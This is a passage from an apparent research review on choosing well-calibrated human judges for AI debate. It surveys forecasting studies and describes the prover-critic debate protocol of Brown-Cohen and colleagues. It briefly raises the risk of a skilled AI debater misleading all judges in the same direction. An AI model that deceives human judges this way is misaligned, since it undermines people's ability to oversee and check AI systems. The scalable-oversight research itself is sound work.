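| Bayesian reasoning, harder version | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Consistency of everyday risk estimates | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Consistency of probabilities for related statements | 0.33 | 0.18 |

On the quiz, calibration correlated at 0.44 with the share of questions people answered correctly. After controlling for that share, fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection had no clear relationship with calibration. More able people looked better calibrated because they knew more of the answers.

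With 170 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Only the two measures of consistency barely reach that threshold, and either result could be due to chance, given how many tests there were. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who gives probabilities that fit together has at least thought about what the numbers mean, while solving a matrix puzzle doesn't involve probabilities.

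The calibration measure was probably very noisy, because the quiz in the released software has only 30 questions, some of them deliberately impossible to answer. This may be why numeracy showed no relationship with calibration here but a modest one in the Swedish study, which used 100 statements per person.

Merkle and colleagues found the calibration score generally uninformative and left it out of the adaptive test. This was reasonable because they wanted a single estimate of general ability, and calibration was only weakly related to the other scores. They acknowledged that a test that appears uninformative in such a model might still measure a particular aspect of forecasting. The weak relationship is a reason to test calibration separately when choosing judges.

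Even so, a judge who discriminates well is useful. If the claims a judge rates at 90% reliably turn out to be true 70% of the time, a debate protocol could correct the judge's probabilities, but no correction will help a judge who can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The correction would work only if the judge's bias were stable, which the hard-easy effect makes unlikely unless the questions are about equally hard.

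## Past forecasting accuracy as a predictor

A track record is more direct evidence of skill than any test score. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) reported that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else. But a record takes months to build, and almost all research on track records measures accuracy rather than calibration.

### Estimating skill from a track record

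Track records are hard to compare because in most forecasting tournaments people choose their own questions and can revise their forecasts until the outcome is known. Someone who picks easy questions or waits until the last week to forecast will get a better average Brier score than an equally skilled person who doesn't.

Himmelstein and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with this. All three first convert each Brier score into another number. For a yes-or-no question, this number is the probability the person gave to what happened. A further transformation turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 16% into −1. Without these steps, a few very bad forecasts would have too much influence because the errors are squared.

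The simplest method is to compare each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question, then take a plain average of the differences. This adjusts for question difficulty but not for when people made their forecasts.

The second method is a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's skill and every question's difficulty together:

score = overall average + person's skill + easiness of question + effect of time remaining + error

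A model of this kind also pulls the estimates for people with few forecasts towards the average, so two lucky guesses aren't enough to give someone a high estimate.

The third is an item-response model, similar to the one Merkle and colleagues used for their adaptive test:

score = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

Here θ is the person's skill and t is the time left until the outcome. An average forecaster's expected score is b₀ long before the outcome and rises to b₁ at the end, and b₂ sets how fast it rises. The parameter λ measures how strongly scores on the question depend on skill.

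Suppose b₀ is 0 and b₁ is 1, so an average forecaster gives the true outcome 50% early on and 84% at the end. If λ is 0.3, someone one standard deviation above average gives it 62% early on and 90% at the end. An early 62% is therefore better evidence of skill than a late 84%. If λ is only 0.05, the skilled person's early forecast is 52%, so the question hardly helps to tell the two people apart.

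Researchers still disagree about how to account for timing. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that the usual scoring rules reward people for waiting. A plain Brier score counts only the days after a person's first forecast. Some researchers fill in the earlier days with the group's average score, but late starters can still gain because the group's forecasts usually improve as more information comes out. Schuler and colleagues propose giving errors more weight as the outcome approaches, since they should be easier to avoid by then. Under this rule, a person who starts out wrong and ends up right scores better than one who starts out right and ends up wrong, because Schuler and colleagues attribute the second person's early success to luck.

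They tried several such rules on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters, and the rules led to different conclusions about who was most skilled. Training in probability and working in a team, which earlier researchers had found to improve accuracy, may not improve foresight as they define it. They recommend a rule in which the weights rise steadily, because it gives superforecasters better scores than the others do. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the tournament had chosen its superforecasters by their Brier scores.

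Anyone testing debate judges could avoid most of these problems by giving every candidate the same questions at the same time. Plain averages would then compare the candidates fairly.

### Records and traits in two forecasting seasons

Himmelstein and colleagues studied how quickly a forecaster's track record becomes a better predictor of accuracy than tests of ability and thinking style. They used data from two seasons of a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency ran in 2018 and 2019. In season 1, 326 unpaid volunteers forecast 188 events, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. In season 2, 547 paid online workers forecast 398 events. The workers had to make at least five forecasts a week to be paid, and they answered about 55 questions each on average, compared with about 14 for the volunteers.

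The researchers ordered the questions by when their outcomes became known. They estimated people's skill from the earliest questions and used it to explain accuracy on later ones. Their full model also included test scores, age, gender, education, and how many forecasts each person had made. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy between forecasters the models explained.

| Information in the model | Season 1 | Season 2 |
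|---|---|---|
| Traits and demographics only | 14% | 11% |
| With 80 resolved questions, item-response model | 57% | 35% |
| With 200 resolved questions, item-response model | – | 53% |
| With the most resolved questions, hierarchical model | 41% | 48% |
| With the most resolved questions, plain average | 34% | 41% |

(The last two rows use 80 questions in season 1 and 200 in season 2.)

Past performance outweighed the trait measures once about 20 questions had resolved. People could skip questions, so they had not necessarily answered all 20. Skipping also helps to explain why the season 2 figures rose more slowly. When 80 questions had resolved, forecasters in the season 1 analysis had made 203 forecasts each on average, compared with 34 in season 2.

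"Past performance" also includes how active a forecaster has been. Until about 40 questions had resolved in season 1, the best predictor of future accuracy was the number of forecasts a person had made. Keen volunteers who kept revisiting their questions did better. Among the paid workers, whose workloads were more alike, estimated skill predicted accuracy better than the other performance measures from the start. Judges who all had to do the same amount of work would be more like the paid workers, so their activity would probably be of little use in predicting their accuracy.

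The trait measures were less consistent between seasons. Education accounted for 44% of what traits and demographics explained in season 1 but for almost nothing in season 2, when only 11% of the forecasters had a degree. Ability tests were useful in both seasons.

Himmelstein and colleagues then ran a stricter test, predicting accuracy on questions they had not used to build the models. In season 1, they estimated skill from 60 questions, fitted the models on the next 64 and tested them on the last 64. In season 2, the corresponding numbers were 150, 150 and 98. These are the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

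| Basis of the prediction | Season 1 | Season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Record, plain average | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Record, hierarchical model | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Record, item-response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Record, item-response model, plus traits | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once a record of past forecasting accuracy was available, test scores added nothing to the prediction. The hierarchical model did about as well as the item-response model, and it takes seconds to run instead of an hour or more.

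A correlation of 0.41 explains only 17% of the variation, which is low compared with the earlier percentages. This is partly because those percentages describe differences in underlying skill, after the model separates out random error, while the correlations describe scores on a limited number of new questions, which luck also affects. The correlations are a better guide to how often an organiser would pick the wrong people.

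Picking the wrong people matters less if the organiser averages their answers. When Himmelstein and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts in season 1, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.271 (on the 0 to 2 scale). Giving more weight to people with good test scores improved this to 0.239, and favouring those with good records improved it to 0.238. In season 2, weighting by test scores improved the crowd's score from 0.339 to 0.331, and weighting by records improved it to 0.324. Even a crude ranking of forecasters achieved most of the improvement in season 1.

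Both seasons also included a quiz that measured overconfidence directly by asking people true-or-false questions about world politics and how sure they were of their answers. People with higher overconfidence scores tended to make less accurate forecasts each season (correlations of about −0.14). But when the researchers divided up the explained variation among all the traits, quiz overconfidence accounted for only 1 percentage point in season 1 and 0.3 in season 2. They called its usefulness inconsistent.

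The quiz was probably too short to measure calibration well. In season 1, it had 49 usable questions, and the researchers counted people as well calibrated if their overconfidence score was within about 0.045 of zero. A perfectly calibrated person who expected to get about 70% right would fall outside that range nearly half the time by chance. The season 2 quiz had only 15 questions, and its knowledge score had an internal consistency of zero.

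### Judging forecasters before outcomes are known

At the start of a tournament nobody has a track record, so organisers need some other way to tell who is skilled. This problem is worse when questions take years to resolve. Organisers can use traits such as numeracy, but researchers have also found several methods that use the forecasts themselves.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, suggested using agreement with peers to evaluate forecasters while their questions are still open. A proxy score is a Brier score with the crowd's probability in place of the outcome. If a person's forecast is p and the crowd's combined forecast is c, the score on the 0 to 2 scale is 2(p − c)², and lower is better.

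This works because crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members. If the crowd's probability is right, a person's expected Brier score is:

2(p − c)² + 2c(1 − c)

The second part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the person closest to the crowd has the best expected score.

A proxy score penalises people who know better than the crowd. If the crowd says 70%, someone who says 60% gets a proxy score of 0.02 and someone who says 90% gets 0.08. If the event happens, their real Brier scores will be 0.32 and 0.02. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, scored 1,233 forecasters by how much each one contributed to the crowd's accuracy relative to the rest. This measure can reward unusual knowledge, but it again requires waiting for outcomes.

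Irving and Askell wanted a way to select debate judges without an independent source of truth, and scoring them by how well they agree with their peers is one. But this method would be dangerous if a skilled debater could mislead most judges in the same way, because the few who saw through the trick would get the worst scores.

A second approach is to look at how people revise their forecasts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions. Someone who moves from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has updated by 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28. The typical forecaster updated about once per question, by about 20 points.

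The most accurate people made small, frequent updates. The size of a person's updates on one set of questions correlated at 0.45 with their Brier score on another set, and the number of updates correlated at −0.32. Both habits were very stable. In a model that also included fluid intelligence, political knowledge and actively open-minded thinking, update size was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Update size added little once the model included past accuracy.

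Making small updates and updating often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small updates scored higher on fluid intelligence and had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often had first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but they improved more while a question was open and clicked on more news links.

Telling people to make smaller updates would not help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, final Brier scores got up to 4% worse. About 65% of people would have done better with slightly larger updates. A debate judge who gives a probability after each speech would produce a similar series of updates, but large changes might be reasonable there because one argument can settle the question. Atanasov and colleagues doubted that their results would apply where large shifts are common.

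A third sign of skill is consistency among related probabilities. If someone says that a bill has a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, their probabilities add up to 120%. The nearest consistent pair is 60% and 40%, and the distance to it measures how inconsistent the person is. Many tournament websites force answers to add up to 100%, so the psychologist Emily Ho developed a separate test of consistency. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of more than 40 ways to identify good forecasters, reports that scores on the 18-item version of her test correlated at −0.50 with Brier scores, and scores on the 9-item version at −0.39. Pilot data from Merkle and colleagues tentatively suggested that consistency is also related to calibration, which makes this test more interesting for choosing judges than a test of general ability.

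The fourth approach measures calibration itself. In Cooke's method, which organisations can use to weight expert opinions, experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the testers already know. Their scores depend on how often the ranges contain the true values and how informative the ranges are, so experts cannot score well just by giving very wide ones. The overconfidence quiz in the two seasons loosely adapted this method, and Himmelstein and colleagues described it as a narrow attempt that did not test the method properly.

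Using questions with known answers also removes most of the delay in building a track record. A candidate judge could put probabilities on a hundred settled claims in an afternoon and get a score the same day, whereas a forecaster has to wait for the outcomes.

People's written explanations may also help identify good forecasters. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, trained computer models to recognise good forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, from the first explanation each person wrote. Of the 100 people the models ranked highest, 64 to 67 belonged to the more accurate half of forecasters. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast, which requires knowing the outcome, found 62. The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, expressed more uncertainty and referred more to past events, but candidates who knew this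 could easily imitate these features.

### How the measures compare

Correlations from different studies are hard to compare because the questions and participants differ, so Atanasov and Himmelstein tested many of the measures on the same 515 forecasters. They randomly split each person's questions in half and used measures from one half to predict accuracy on the other. They measured traits such as fluid intelligence with separate tests. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

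| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on other questions | Stability between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with peers, all forecasts | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Past discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with peers, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Small updates | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Past calibration | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.27 | – |
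| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | – |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | – |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Past forecasting accuracy was the best predictor. Among predictors that don't require knowing outcomes, agreement with peers was the best. Self-rated expertise was useless as a predictor, although people rated themselves very consistently.

Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the measures in a model that drops weak predictors. Even after they added past accuracy, the model kept both the boldness of people's first forecasts and how closely those forecasts agreed with the crowd's. The most promising forecasters were close to the crowd but slightly more willing to go near 0% or 100%. The researchers acknowledged that this might partly reflect how they calculated the crowd's forecast.

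The 0.74 correlation overstates how well a track record predicts later accuracy, because both halves came from the same period. From one season to the next, forecasters' rankings correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44. These lower figures are more relevant to hiring forecasters for next year. The tournament's prediction markets, where participants traded instead of stating probabilities, had even less stable rankings (0.25 and 0.18).

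The item-response model's skill estimates here had a surprisingly weak correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the other half of the questions, even though a similar model had performed best in the two seasons that Himmelstein and colleagues studied. Atanasov and Himmelstein concluded that such models may suit settings where most people answer most questions. But Himmelstein and colleagues had found theirs effective even with many missing answers, so the case for the more complicated method is not settled.

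### Whether an accurate record implies good calibration

Miscalibration worsens a Brier score, so accurate forecasters should be somewhat better calibrated than inaccurate ones. But a person can also get a good score mainly through discrimination.

Zong and colleagues ranked 2,284 forecasters on Good Judgment Open by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and plotted calibration curves for the top 500 and bottom 500. They presented these curves and yearly scores as evidence that the two groups really differed, but did not quantify the difference in calibration.

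Even a large gap between such curves would be weak evidence that an accurate record predicts calibration. The researchers ranked people on forecasts that also went into the curves, so people whose forecasts happened to be badly miscalibrated were more likely to be placed in the bottom group. Most people in both groups had written few forecasts with explanations, about nine each on average, so luck probably affected the ranking.

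A group's calibration curve can also hide individual errors. Suppose half the group says 80% when 70% would be right, and the other half says 80% when 90% would be right. If both halves make the same number of these forecasts, 80% of the events will happen and the group will look perfectly calibrated, even though none of its members is.

The Good Judgment Project data provide clearer evidence. Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters into four groups by how they updated their forecasts, then split each group's Brier score (on the 0 to 2 scale) into its components. They calculated these scores on different questions from those used to form the groups.

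| How people updated | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent updates | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent updates | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent updates | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

The best group was also the best calibrated. However, calibration accounted for only 15% of the difference in Brier score between the best and worst groups (0.021 of 0.140), and discrimination accounted for the rest. Of the two middle groups, the more accurate one was less well calibrated.

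Atanasov and Himmelstein likewise concluded that most individual forecasters were fairly well calibrated and that the best ones stood out mainly through discrimination. A person's calibration on one half of the questions correlated at 0.36 with their accuracy on the other half. Correcting for the unreliability of both scores raises this to 0.36 / √(0.67 × 0.74), or about 0.51. Accuracy and calibration are clearly related, but many accurate people are not especially well calibrated.

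Past calibration predicts calibration on new questions better than past accuracy does. In Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration on short-term forecasts correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. In the Good Judgment Project, calibration on one half of the data correlated at 0.67 with calibration on the other. If these scores are normally distributed, the most accurate 10% of people on one half would be about 0.6 standard deviations better calibrated than average on the other half, while the best-calibrated 10% would be about 1.2 standard deviations better.

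The second figure may be too high because people who answered few questions would tend to look miscalibrated by chance in both halves. Giving every candidate the same number of questions would remove this effect.

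## What set superforecasters apart

Superforecasters, Irving and Askell's model for superjudges, are the best-known people selected for a record of accurate probabilities. They were better calibrated than other participants in the Good Judgment Project and much more accurate. But as soon as the project identified them, it gave them better teammates, a title and a reason to work harder. An organiser who only screens judges should therefore expect worse results than the superforecasters achieved.

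### How the project chose and treated them

The project chose its first superforecasters after a tournament that ran from September 2011 to April 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people took part in 12 conditions, which differed in training and in how much contact forecasters had with each other. The project took the five best performers from each condition and put these 60 people into five teams of 12 for the second year. They were not quite the 60 most accurate people overall, because someone who came sixth in a strong condition missed out even if they had beaten the leaders of a weak one.

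The project paid people for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, so money was not much of an incentive. But the title of superforecaster carried prestige, and the superforecaster teams worked hard. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that their members were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

The table gives average Brier scores (0 to 2) in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

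| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Regular teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Regular teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week.

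Superforecasters also stayed ahead. People who do exceptionally well once usually do less well the next time, because luck contributed to the first result. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015) reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters did not follow this pattern for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions and a wide range of topics.

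Selection alone probably can't explain that. Forecasters' rankings in the project correlated at only about 0.4 from one season to the next. The top 2% of a normal distribution average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.4 they should average only about one standard deviation above it the following year. This calculation is rough, but something seems to have raised the superforecasters' performance after the project chose them, and the elite teams are the most likely cause.

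### Traits and effort

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) reported in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project's better forecasters scored higher on tests of ability, political knowledge and open-minded thinking. These forecasters also enjoyed intellectual challenges, were competitive, and believed that forecasting skill comes from long practice rather than inborn talent. Superforecasters had many of these traits. They were also more likely to have a secular worldview and less likely to attribute coincidences to fate, which Mellers and colleagues thought made them more willing to treat their beliefs as hypotheses to test.

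Superforecasters probably scored only modestly higher than other participants on these tests. In the project, accuracy correlated at 0.23 with matrix reasoning and 0.10 with open-minded thinking. If these relationships are linear, the most accurate 2% of participants would average about 0.6 standard deviations above the others on matrix reasoning and 0.2 on open-minded thinking. Almost three in ten ordinary participants would then outscore the typical superforecaster on matrix reasoning, and about four in ten on open-minded thinking, so the tests could not have picked out the superforecasters.

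The difference in effort was much larger. In the second year, superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions each and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 61 questions and 1.6 forecasts for members of regular teams. Mellers and colleagues called frequent updating the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy, although the size of updates was a better predictor among forecasters who worked alone. Frequent updating helps forecasters because news keeps arriving. It would be of little use to a judge working from a finished transcript, who receives no new information.

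The superforecasters' careful use of the probability scale seems more relevant to judging. Rounding their probabilities to the nearest 10% made their Brier scores significantly worse, so the finer distinctions must have carried information. A debate protocol that offered judges only a few verbal categories, such as "likely" and "very likely", would waste this skill.

### Calibration in the tournament

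Ordinary participants were already well calibrated, so superforecasters had little room to be better calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people, excluding superforecasters, made on 344 questions over three years. They compared the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, an overconfidence score of about 0.02. Earlier studies, few of them about forecasting, had found an average of about 0.09, and the experts in Tetlock's study of political judgment had scored about 0.12.

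| Condition | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 0.043 |
| Working alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 0.020 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 0.028 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.007 |

The training took about an hour. It warned people about overconfidence and included a quiz on which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been. Its benefits lasted throughout the forecasting year. Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, while teamwork mainly made people right more often. Extra years of experience did not improve calibration, and people who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably better calibrated on it.

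People made their worst errors when they were certain. They gave 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of their 95% forecasts. In the 2014 study by Mellers and colleagues, 100% forecasts were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. This is a risk for probabilistic debate, because a protocol that multiplies probabilities treats a subclaim rated at 100% as settled.

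Among people in trained teams, real differences in overconfidence were probably small. In Moore and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of individual overconfidence scores ranged from 0.073 in trained teams to 0.125 in untrained ones, but chance would produce much of this spread. A perfectly calibrated person who answered 65 questions, the average in the study, would still get a score about 0.06 away from zero by chance.

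Superforecasters were better than members of trained regular teams at both calibration and discrimination. Judging by the test statistics in the 2014 study, the gap was about 1.6 standard deviations for calibration and 0.6 for discrimination. Comparing these gaps is a misleading way to judge which skill mattered more. The regular forecasters were close to perfect calibration on average, so even a gap of many standard deviations could make little difference to Brier scores. People who answer fewer questions also look more miscalibrated by chance, and regular team members answered far fewer. Mellers and colleagues attributed the superforecasters' accuracy in large part to discrimination, and their calibration curves show that even superforecasters were slightly overconfident.

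### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided forecasting error differently in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the relevant evidence that a person's forecasts reflect. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

In their example, forecasters give the probability that a fair coin tossed twice lands heads both times. The Brier scores below, on the 0 to 1 scale, follow from this example.

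| Forecaster | Probability of two heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Also learns the result of the first toss | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 50% after heads, 0% after tails | 0.250 |

Suppose two people forecast whether two fair coin tosses will both come up heads. One sees the first toss, and the other sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first. Both say 50% half the time and 0% half the time, but the second person's forecasts reflect only noise. They are also badly calibrated, because two heads come up 25% of the time whichever probability that person gives.

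With real events, researchers can't see what evidence each person used, so they have to infer these quantities from many forecasts. The model imagines adding up all the evidence that will ever bear on an event into one number, Z, which has a variance of 1. The event happens if Z is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, F. Then:

bias = mean of F − mean of Z

information = covariance of F and Z

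noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything. In the model, forecasters don't realise their reading contains bias or noise, and they report the probability that would be right if it contained neither.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, on 140 yes-or-no questions. They defined "yes" as a change from the status quo, so positive bias means expecting change too often.

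| | Working alone, untrained | Regular teams, trained | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over each of the other groups, lower bias for roughly 30%, and better information for slightly less than 20%. These shares are averages over every possible order of improving the three components, because the benefit of improving one depends on the levels of the others. According to the model, superforecasters were almost certainly less noisy than trained teams, but the probability that they were less biased was only 73%.

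Satopää and colleagues concluded that discipline may matter more than creativity, whereas earlier accounts had emphasised superforecasters' ability to spot subtle clues in the news. Part of this result follows from how superforecasters were selected, though, because very noisy forecasters could hardly have had Brier scores good enough to qualify.

The finding that half of the superforecasters' advantage came from lower noise doesn't mean that half of it came from better calibration. Noise worsens calibration by pushing people's probabilities too far towards 0% and 100%, so the model counts overconfidence as noise and not as bias. But noise also worsens discrimination, because it makes likely events harder to tell from unlikely ones.

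Organisers can also reduce noise without finding exceptional people, by averaging many people's forecasts. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reported in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that almost all of the improvement of such averages over a typical individual comes from lower noise. Averaging the probabilities of several ordinary judges might therefore provide some of the benefit of superforecasters. Averaging would not help if a debater had misled all the judges in the same direction, because it doesn't remove a shared bias.

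About ten days before a question's outcome, the superforecasters lost their low bias and became more biased than regular teams, because the average probability they gave to change fell below the rate at which change occurred. Satopää and colleagues suspected that they were trying too hard to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will usually score slightly better and occasionally score much worse. A person who wants above all to come first may take that risk. If this explanation is right, ranking judges against each other could make their probabilities less honest, even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty on average.

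### What selection found and what treatment added

Mellers and colleagues concluded in 2015 that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created". They gave four mutually reinforcing explanations: cognitive abilities and styles, forecasting skills, motivation, and a richer working environment. But the project did not randomly assign some top performers to keep working alone, so nobody can measure how much the elite teams contributed.

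The project randomly assigned ordinary participants to training and teams, so we can roughly estimate how much those treatments helped. In the middle two weeks of a question, untrained people working alone had a Brier score of 0.39, trained teams 0.28 and superforecasters 0.19. Training and ordinary teamwork accounted for 0.11 of the 0.20 gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters, slightly more than half. In the first week, they accounted for less than a third. The rest of the gap combines the superforecasters' own skill with the benefit of having other superforecasters as teammates.

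Training alone had a smaller effect. Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the four years. That is a good improvement for so little training, but it would not turn an average participant into a superforecaster.

Teamwork also makes people's forecasts less independent. When the project averaged the forecasts of many people who worked alone, it got the best results if it then moved the average well towards 0% or 100%. This helps because each person has only part of the evidence, so the plain average is too cautious. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecaster teams needed no such adjustment, because their members had already shared what they knew. A second superforecaster from the same team would therefore add less information than an equally skilled person working independently.

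### The dispute over strategic choices

The estimated benefits of training and teamwork are disputed. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the first two years of the tournament, using item-response models to separate ability from strategic choices such as picking easy questions or forecasting late. In the best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork on ability became much smaller or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

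The strategic traits also distinguished superforecasters from other participants. Hauenstein and colleagues concluded that this makes it hard to identify why the superforecasters succeeded.

The original researchers had anticipated part of this objection. They standardised scores within each question and found that training and teamwork still predicted accuracy after accounting for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. The new analysis goes further by treating strategic choices as lasting traits of the forecaster.

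In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replied that accurate forecasters need to be skilled at choosing questions and timing forecasts. She proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which all forecasters would answer the same questions in the same period, while the researchers varied training and teamwork.

Superforecasters probably did not succeed mainly by exploiting the rules. They answered 95 questions on average in a year when 114 counted towards the scores, so they had little room to pick only easy ones. They were also well ahead in the first week of a question, before anyone could benefit from waiting. But their constant updating may well have helped their scores, and it could be among the habits that the new model treats as strategic.

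The narrower idea of ability, which leaves out skill at picking questions or waiting for news, is more useful for choosing debate judges. An organiser would normally decide which debates a judge sees and when the verdict is due, so that skill would not help a judge, even if Mellers is right that it is real. The experiment she proposed would be much closer to a test of judges than the original tournament was.

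### Checks outside the tournament

*ForecastBench*, a set of forecasting questions for comparing AI systems with people, avoids some of these problems. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the same 200 questions. They drew up the questions only ten days before the forecasts were due, so nobody could gain much by waiting. The best AI models of the time did about as well as the public's median forecast but significantly worse than the superforecasters' median, so the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the public. Taking a median removes much of the noise in individual forecasts, so their lead probably did not come only from being less noisy.

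This result concerns accuracy, measured by Brier scores, not calibration. When a question from a prediction market or forecasting website had not resolved, the researchers scored each forecast against that site's latest crowd forecast, so those scores measured agreement with other forecasters. These superforecasters also already had strong records in competitions, so their lead again reflects experience as well as talent.

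Superforecasters had less of an advantage over people who knew the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including superforecasters and experts, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. On the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

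The superforecasters were chosen for general forecasting skill, so matching the experts is impressive. It also suggests that an organiser could find equally accurate people by looking for subject knowledge, at least on questions like these. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so adding experts to a panel of superforecasters would not have corrected either error.

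## What debate protocols ask of a judge and how human judges have done

Well-calibrated judges are useful only if a debate protocol uses their probabilities. A protocol could have the judge answer one small yes-or-no question. It could put the same question to people many times and treat the share who say yes as a probability. Or it could have the judge state a probability directly. Only the last requires calibration, and the main theoretical protocols don't include it. In those protocols, the AI systems give the probabilities and people's answers serve as a check. Experimenters, however, have often asked human judges for probabilities. The judges have usually picked the right answer, but their confidence has been less reliable.

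### Asking the same question millions of times

Theorists model the judge as a human oracle, a source that answers each question, possibly with some randomness. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) used this model to design debates in which people check only one step of a long argument. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater, the prover, writes out every step of its argument, and the other, the critic, points to a step that it claims is wrong. A human judges only whether that step is correct, and the answer decides the debate.

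People don't always agree, so a second version treats their answers as random. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and its instructions say to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a particular study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment. The debate goes as follows:

1. At each step, the prover states the probability that a human would answer yes. For example, it might give a 75% chance that a human would call a certain study flawed.
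2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3. Neither debater can rig the result if the other picks its number honestly.
3. If the result is no higher than the prover's probability, the protocol records a yes for this step. Otherwise it records a no. The debate then moves to the next step.
4. The critic can stop the debate at any step by disputing the prover's probability. The protocol then collects r human answers to the question. The prover loses if the share of yes answers differs from its probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise it wins.
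5. If the critic never objects, the answer recorded at the last step decides the debate.

The values of d and r depend on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in people's answers. If the chance of a yes changes by up to one percentage point on every question, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K points. The paper sets:

d = 150K, rounded up

r = 192d² × ln 100

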